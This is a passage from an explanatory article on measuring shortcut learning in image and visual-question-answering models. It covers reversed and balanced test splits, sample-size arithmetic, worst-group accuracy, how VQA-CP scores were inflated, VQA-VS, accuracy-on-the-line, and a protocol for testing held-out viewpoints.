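The number of combinations doubles with each two-valued cue added. Four such cues and two classes give 32 combinations, so a test with 50 images of each needs 1,600 images. Balancing each cue separately takes fewer images, but two cues together may still reveal the class, as Feng and colleagues showed with their code letters.

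A test split that reverses the confound's correlation with the label is more sensitive to a shortcut than a balanced split. In a simulation from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in the test. An ordinarily trained model scored nearly 99% on the training data but only 14% on the test. A model that could use only shape scored about 85% on both.

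However, a model could also score 98% on that reversed test by always giving the opposite of the answer the colour suggested. A good score on a reversed test is convincing only if the same model also does well when the cue suggests the right answer.

Test results also depend on whether the training images include a source in which the cue's relation to the label is reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) examined coloured digits from several sources. Standard methods did well where colour had its usual relation to the label and badly where that relation was reversed. A large gap remained after adding another training source with the usual relation, but adding one with a reversed relation brought the worst result much closer to the others. Testers therefore need to report how often the cue is misleading in the training data as well as in the test data.

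Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, argue against balancing the training set for tests of robustness, because subtle cues will remain and be harder to study. They recommend training on examples that fit the cues and testing on examples that don't. In one experiment, they grouped pairs of sentences by similarity and treated those with an unusual label for their group as counterexamples. A language model trained on all the data got 71.9% of the counterexamples right. Its accuracy on them fell to 50.5% when the counterexamples were removed from training, but was 71.9% when the same number of examples were removed at random, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the fall.

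### Too few conflicting images

Take a test of 2,000 images, evenly divided between two classes, in which the cue conflicts with the label in 5%. Only 100 images conflict, 50 in each class. If a model gets half of one class's conflicting images right, the 95% interval for its accuracy is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.139,

or about 14 percentage points either way. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Narrowing the interval to five points takes about 384 conflicting images per class. At 5% of the total, that means a test of about 15,400 images, so it is usually easier to look for conflicting images deliberately.

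The calculation assumes that the images are independent. They aren't if the 50 images show ten patients five times each and a model tends to get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong. If the correlation between its results on images of the same patient is 0.5, the 50 images give about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the interval widens to 24 points either way.

Researchers often report *worst-group accuracy*. They divide the test set by class and cue, for example into landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and give the accuracy for the group where the model does worst, so success on a common group can't offset failure on a rare one. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports both this and average accuracy on three collections of photographs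 in which the surroundings tend to predict the object.

But the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of four groups, and each group has 50 test images, its measured worst-group accuracy will average about 86%. With 16 groups, it will average about 82%. A comparison between two models is fair only if both are tested on the same images, divided into the same groups, and even then a small difference may be due to chance.

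### How researchers gamed VQA-CP

VQA-CP reorganises VQA v2 so that a model can't succeed by giving the usual answer to each type of question. It sorts the questions into 65 types by their opening words, groups those with the same type and answer, and assigns each group at random to training or testing. If most "Is there a" questions in training have the answer "yes", most of those in the test will have the answer "no".

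Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that most methods for VQA-CP exploited the way its training and test splits were built. The common answers in training were roughly the rare ones in the test, so a model could raise its score by avoiding answers that had been common. They demonstrated this with a method that uses only the type of question and ignores the image and the rest of the question. It picks an answer at random, weighting each one by the inverse of its frequency in training for that question type. If 80% of the training answers were "yes" and 20% were "no", the weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5, so the method answers "no" 80% of the time.

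They compared it with an ordinary network and two modified ones. One modification blocks the network's highest-scoring answer, so it outputs the second-highest. The other pairs questions with random photographs during training and penalises the network for still giving the right answer, with λ setting the size of the penalty. In the table, "same" refers to questions held out from the VQA-CP training set, which have the same common answers as the training questions.

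| Method | Yes/no, same | Yes/no, VQA-CP test | Other questions, same | Other questions, VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, usual odds | 70.1% | 25.9% | 10.6% | 2.6% |
| Random, inverted odds | 55.4% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary network | 79.5% | 43.0% | 55.7% | 44.0% |
| Favourite answer blocked | 44.1% | 82.4% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random photographs, λ = 5 | 70.7% | 75.1% | 53.4% | 46.0% |
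| Random photographs, λ = 12 | 64.2% | 83.9% | 50.5% | 44.2% |

The random method with inverted odds beat every published method on yes/no questions. The figures for an answer and its opposite can add up to more than 100% because the scoring accepts both when the human annotators disagreed. "Other questions" are those whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number. They have so many possible answers that inversion helps little, and the penalty raised accuracy on them by two points at most. The larger penalty still gave the better overall score because it did so well on yes/no questions.

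VQA-CP has no validation set, the separate images that developers normally use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Most researchers used the test set instead. On a reversed test, this favours settings that make the network invert the usual answers, even if nobody intended that. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that any method for handling new kinds of data is incomplete without a rule for choosing the final model.

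Researchers also checked that their methods still worked on ordinary questions, but only after retraining the network on VQA v2. "Yes" and "no" are about equally common there, so a network trained to avoid common answers has little imbalance to invert. The network with λ = 12 lost 15 points on yes/no questions that resembled its training data, but after retraining on VQA v2 it scored 76.5%, about one point below the ordinary network. Teney and colleagues recommend running both tests on the same trained model and focusing on the questions that are harder to guess.

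The blogger shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, generalises the point, arguing that a benchmark measures the simplest way to improve scores on it. He or she advises designers to consider, before release, what a model would learn if trained on many similar items until it scored 90%. The post also shows how filtering can create the appearance of progress. Suppose the designers keep only the 30% of items that a leading model gets wrong. That model scores 0% on the filtered set, while another model of the same ability, with independent errors, would score 70%. Real models share many errors, so the jump would be smaller, but some of it would still come from chance.

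### Several tests for several cues

VQA-CP also controls only the link between question type and answer. To address this, *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng et al., 2022) introduces VQA-VS, which has nine out-of-distribution tests. Each targets a different cue or combination of cues, including the question type, a keyword in the question and an object in the image. The training set, a validation set and an i.i.d. test all come from one random split, so the training data keep their natural patterns.

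Each of the nine tests consists of questions from the i.i.d. test whose answers are unusual given the cue. For the keyword test, Si and colleagues group the questions by keyword and measure how uneven the answers in each group are. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answer *i* and there are *M* different answers, the measure is

−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *M*,

which is 1 if all the answers are equally common and 0 if one answer accounts for everything. They use the groups that score below 0.9, and keep the answers that occur fewer than 1.2 times the average number of times.

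Suppose 100 questions have the keyword "banana", and the answer is "yellow" for 80, "green" for 15 and "brown" for 5. The measure is 0.56, so the group counts as uneven. The average is 33 questions per answer, which puts the cutoff at 40. The 20 questions with the answers "green" and "brown" go into the keyword test.

The table shows results for UpDn, a standard network of the time; UpDn with two methods for reducing bias (LMH and SSL); and LXMERT, which was pretrained on a large set of images and text.

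| Model | VQA-CP | VQA-VS, i.i.d. test | VQA-VS, question-type test | VQA-VS, average of the nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 41.6% | 65.2% | 32.4% | 46.8% |
| UpDn with LMH | 52.0% | 56.9% | 33.4% | 45.9% |
| UpDn with SSL | 57.6% | 64.8% | 31.4% | 45.6% |
| LXMERT | 47.2% | 72.2% | 36.5% | 53.7% |

The methods that had raised UpDn's score by 10 and 16 points on VQA-CP lowered its average on VQA-VS, partly because of how researchers chose the final models. SSL lowered UpDn's average by 1.2 points when Si and colleagues chose models using the i.i.d. validation set, but raised it by 0.2 when they used out-of-distribution test scores. LXMERT, which has no special defence against shortcuts, did best on all nine tests.

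The results of the nine tests are not independent. For example, 79% of the questions in the question-type test are also in the test for objects in the image. Unusual answers may also be harder to see, or wrong more often, so a low score does not by itself prove that a model used the cue. The keyword test can also miss misleading questions, because Si and colleagues pick the word most strongly associated with the right answer. For "What colour is the rotten banana?", with the answer "brown", that word may be "rotten". The question would then be grouped with others about rotten things, where "brown" is common, and the test could leave it out even though "banana" is misleading.

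For newer vision-language models, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) covers a much wider range of cues, and the best model scored 37.9%.

### When both scores rise together

On many out-of-distribution benchmarks, the models with the best i.i.d. scores also have the best out-of-distribution scores. Researchers call this *accuracy on the line*, because the models fall close to a straight line on a graph of one score against the other. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched the best specialised methods across seven datasets. These results could mean that shortcuts seldom matter in practice.

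In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the benchmarks are at fault. A test can reveal reliance on a cue only if the cue misleads models often enough to harm their accuracy, and in that case in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation across models. Because most leading benchmarks do show such a correlation, Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that they are unsuitable for judging methods meant to remove shortcuts.

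In an invented example with three models, the cue agrees with the label in 95% of images in the i.i.d. test, 93% of images from a new place and 50% of images in a balanced test.

| Model | Agreeing images correct | Conflicting images correct | i.i.d. test | New place | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 20% | 94.1% | 92.5% | 59% |
| B | 94% | 60% | 92.3% | 91.6% | 77% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90% |

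The test on images from the new place ranks the models in the same order as the i.i.d. test, although model A fails on four out of five conflicting images. The cue is almost as reliable there as before, even if the images look very different. Only the balanced test reverses the order.

This argument is limited because the pattern also depends on which models are compared. If none of them used the cue, their scores would rise together even on a well-designed balanced test. The same could happen if they differed greatly in overall ability but only slightly in their reliance on the cue. Accuracy on the line is therefore a good reason to doubt a benchmark's ranking of shortcut-removal methods, but scoring the benchmark's conflicting images separately can still show that a particular model takes a shortcut.

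An average can also hide groups of images on which models with higher i.i.d. accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups with a method called OODSelect. They trained hundreds or thousands of varied models on each collection and recorded which out-of-distribution images each one got right. They then searched for a set of these images, of a chosen size, on which accuracy was negatively correlated with i.i.d. accuracy. The table gives the largest sets for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

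| Collection | What changes in the test | Out-of-distribution images | Largest set with the reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Camelyon, tumour slides | Hospital (number 5) | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS, photographs | Source collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Terra Incognita, camera traps | Location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS, pictures of objects | Drawing style | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

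For chest X-rays, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over all the images but −0.60 over 55,000 of them. Accuracy on the remaining 23% of images must therefore vary enough between models to outweigh the negative trend in the rest.

A search through thousands of images for a negative correlation is likely to find one by chance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by using some models for the search and different ones to measure the correlation. They also showed that the selected sets were not simply the hardest images, since accuracy on the hardest images had little relation to i.i.d. accuracy. In the camera-trap set, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots.

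However, the method doesn't identify the cue, and other factors can contribute to a reversed pattern. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, study how noisy data can break the usual relation between the two scores. The selected images are best used as a starting point in the search for a cue.

### A protocol for held-out views

A test of whether a network can recognise objects from unfamiliar directions has to control for reflections and other resemblances between pictures. The following protocol combines the controls described so far.

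Testers first list the changes that the network already tolerates. They can measure this tolerance by reflecting, shifting, resizing and rotating pictures from the training orientations and checking how often the network's answers stay the same. The list should also include small rotations in depth and matching outlines.

They then count how many test views these changes can reach from the training views. Suppose the objects are symmetric, the camera takes a picture every 10° around the vertical axis, and training covers 0° to 90°. That leaves 26 test views:

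| Test views | Number | Closest relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| 270° to 350° | 9 | Mirror view of a training view |
| 100° | 1 | A 10° turn from a training view |
| 260° | 1 | A 10° turn from a mirror view |
| 110° to 250° | 15 | Same outline or mirrored outline only |

Only the last 15 views give much evidence about unfamiliar directions, and a network that relied on outlines might recognise some of them. If the test also tilts the objects, the testers need to count in-plane rotations, because Cooper and colleagues found that these accounted for much of their networks' success.

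Next, the testers add asymmetric objects. The best comparison uses two versions of each object that differ as little as possible, such as a car with and without a bulky attachment on one side. They train networks on each version with and without flip augmentation. Invented results might look like this:

| Objects | Flip augmentation | Accuracy, 270° to 350° | Accuracy, 110° to 250° |
|---|---|---|---|
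| Symmetric | Yes | 95% | 29% |
| Symmetric | No | 70% | 28% |
| Asymmetric | Yes | 41% | 28% |
| Asymmetric | No | 40% | 28% |

For asymmetric objects, nearness to the training range adds about 12 points of accuracy between 270° and 350°. Symmetry adds another 30 points even without flips, and flips add 25 more. The two kinds of object have almost the same accuracy in the last column, so symmetric objects are not easier in general. An experimenter who tested only symmetric objects with flips might have taken the 95% accuracy as evidence that the network understood depth.

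A stricter version includes an asymmetric object and its mirror twin as two separate classes, so a network that matches reflections will name the wrong object. The twins should appear only in experiments without flip augmentation, because flipping would add pictures of one twin labelled as the other to the training set.

Testers should hold out objects as well as views. They can ask the network whether two pictures show the same object, and report separate scores for familiar objects from familiar directions, familiar objects from new directions, new objects from familiar directions, and new objects from new directions. All pictures of an object, including recoloured or resized copies, should stay on the same side of the split between familiar and new objects. The pictures in each pair should also share enough visible surface to make an answer possible.

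Cue-only baselines show how accurate a model can be using simple resemblance alone. One such baseline can train only on silhouettes. Another can compare each test picture with every training picture and its mirror image, then give the label of the closest match. As in the Test-Set Stress-Test, the baseline should train on data from the same source as the test. If the picture-matching baseline scores 60% at some orientation and a network scores 65%, the network's score is weak evidence that it uses more than resemblance.

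The testers choose settings and decide when to stop training using a validation set from the training orientations, without looking at the held-out ones. Finally, they report accuracy separately for each orientation, along with the number of objects tested. The uncertainty should reflect the number of objects, since several pictures of one car are not independent.

### Cost and realism

The protocol needs more training and more images than a single average does. Training on two kinds of object, each with and without flips, gives four conditions, and five random seeds per condition give 20 networks. Estimating accuracy at one orientation to within five percentage points takes up to 384 objects, or 13,824 pictures at 36 angles. A computer can easily render that many; Grolleau and colleagues rendered 128,000 pictures of cows. Photographing hundreds of real objects on a turntable would be much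 slower, and finding asymmetric twins for them would be harder still. A smaller study can combine neighbouring orientations if it keeps mirror views separate from the rest.

A more basic objection is that removing every cue makes a test unrealistic. Boats are usually on water, so a balanced test would underestimate the practical usefulness of a model that relies on the water. Placing objects on plain backgrounds can also lower a model's score simply because its training data contained few such images.

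Testers can answer much of this objection by recording cues and reporting scores separately for images where the cue agrees with the label and images where it conflicts. Users can then estimate the score for their own conditions. In the invented example, model A will make fewer errors than model C wherever the cue agrees with the label in more than about 90% of images. This method works only if accuracy on each kind of image stays the same under the user's conditions, and it doesn't show which errors do the most harm.

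When the test pictures look unfamiliar, testers can check whether the network does well on new pictures that have the same style but show the training orientations. If it does, the style alone doesn't explain a failure on the held-out orientations.

Most cars and animals are mirror-symmetric, so a developer counting cars in street photographs has no reason to exclude mirror views from the test, provided these views are about as common there as on the street. But a researcher testing whether the network has learned the shape of a car has to score them separately.
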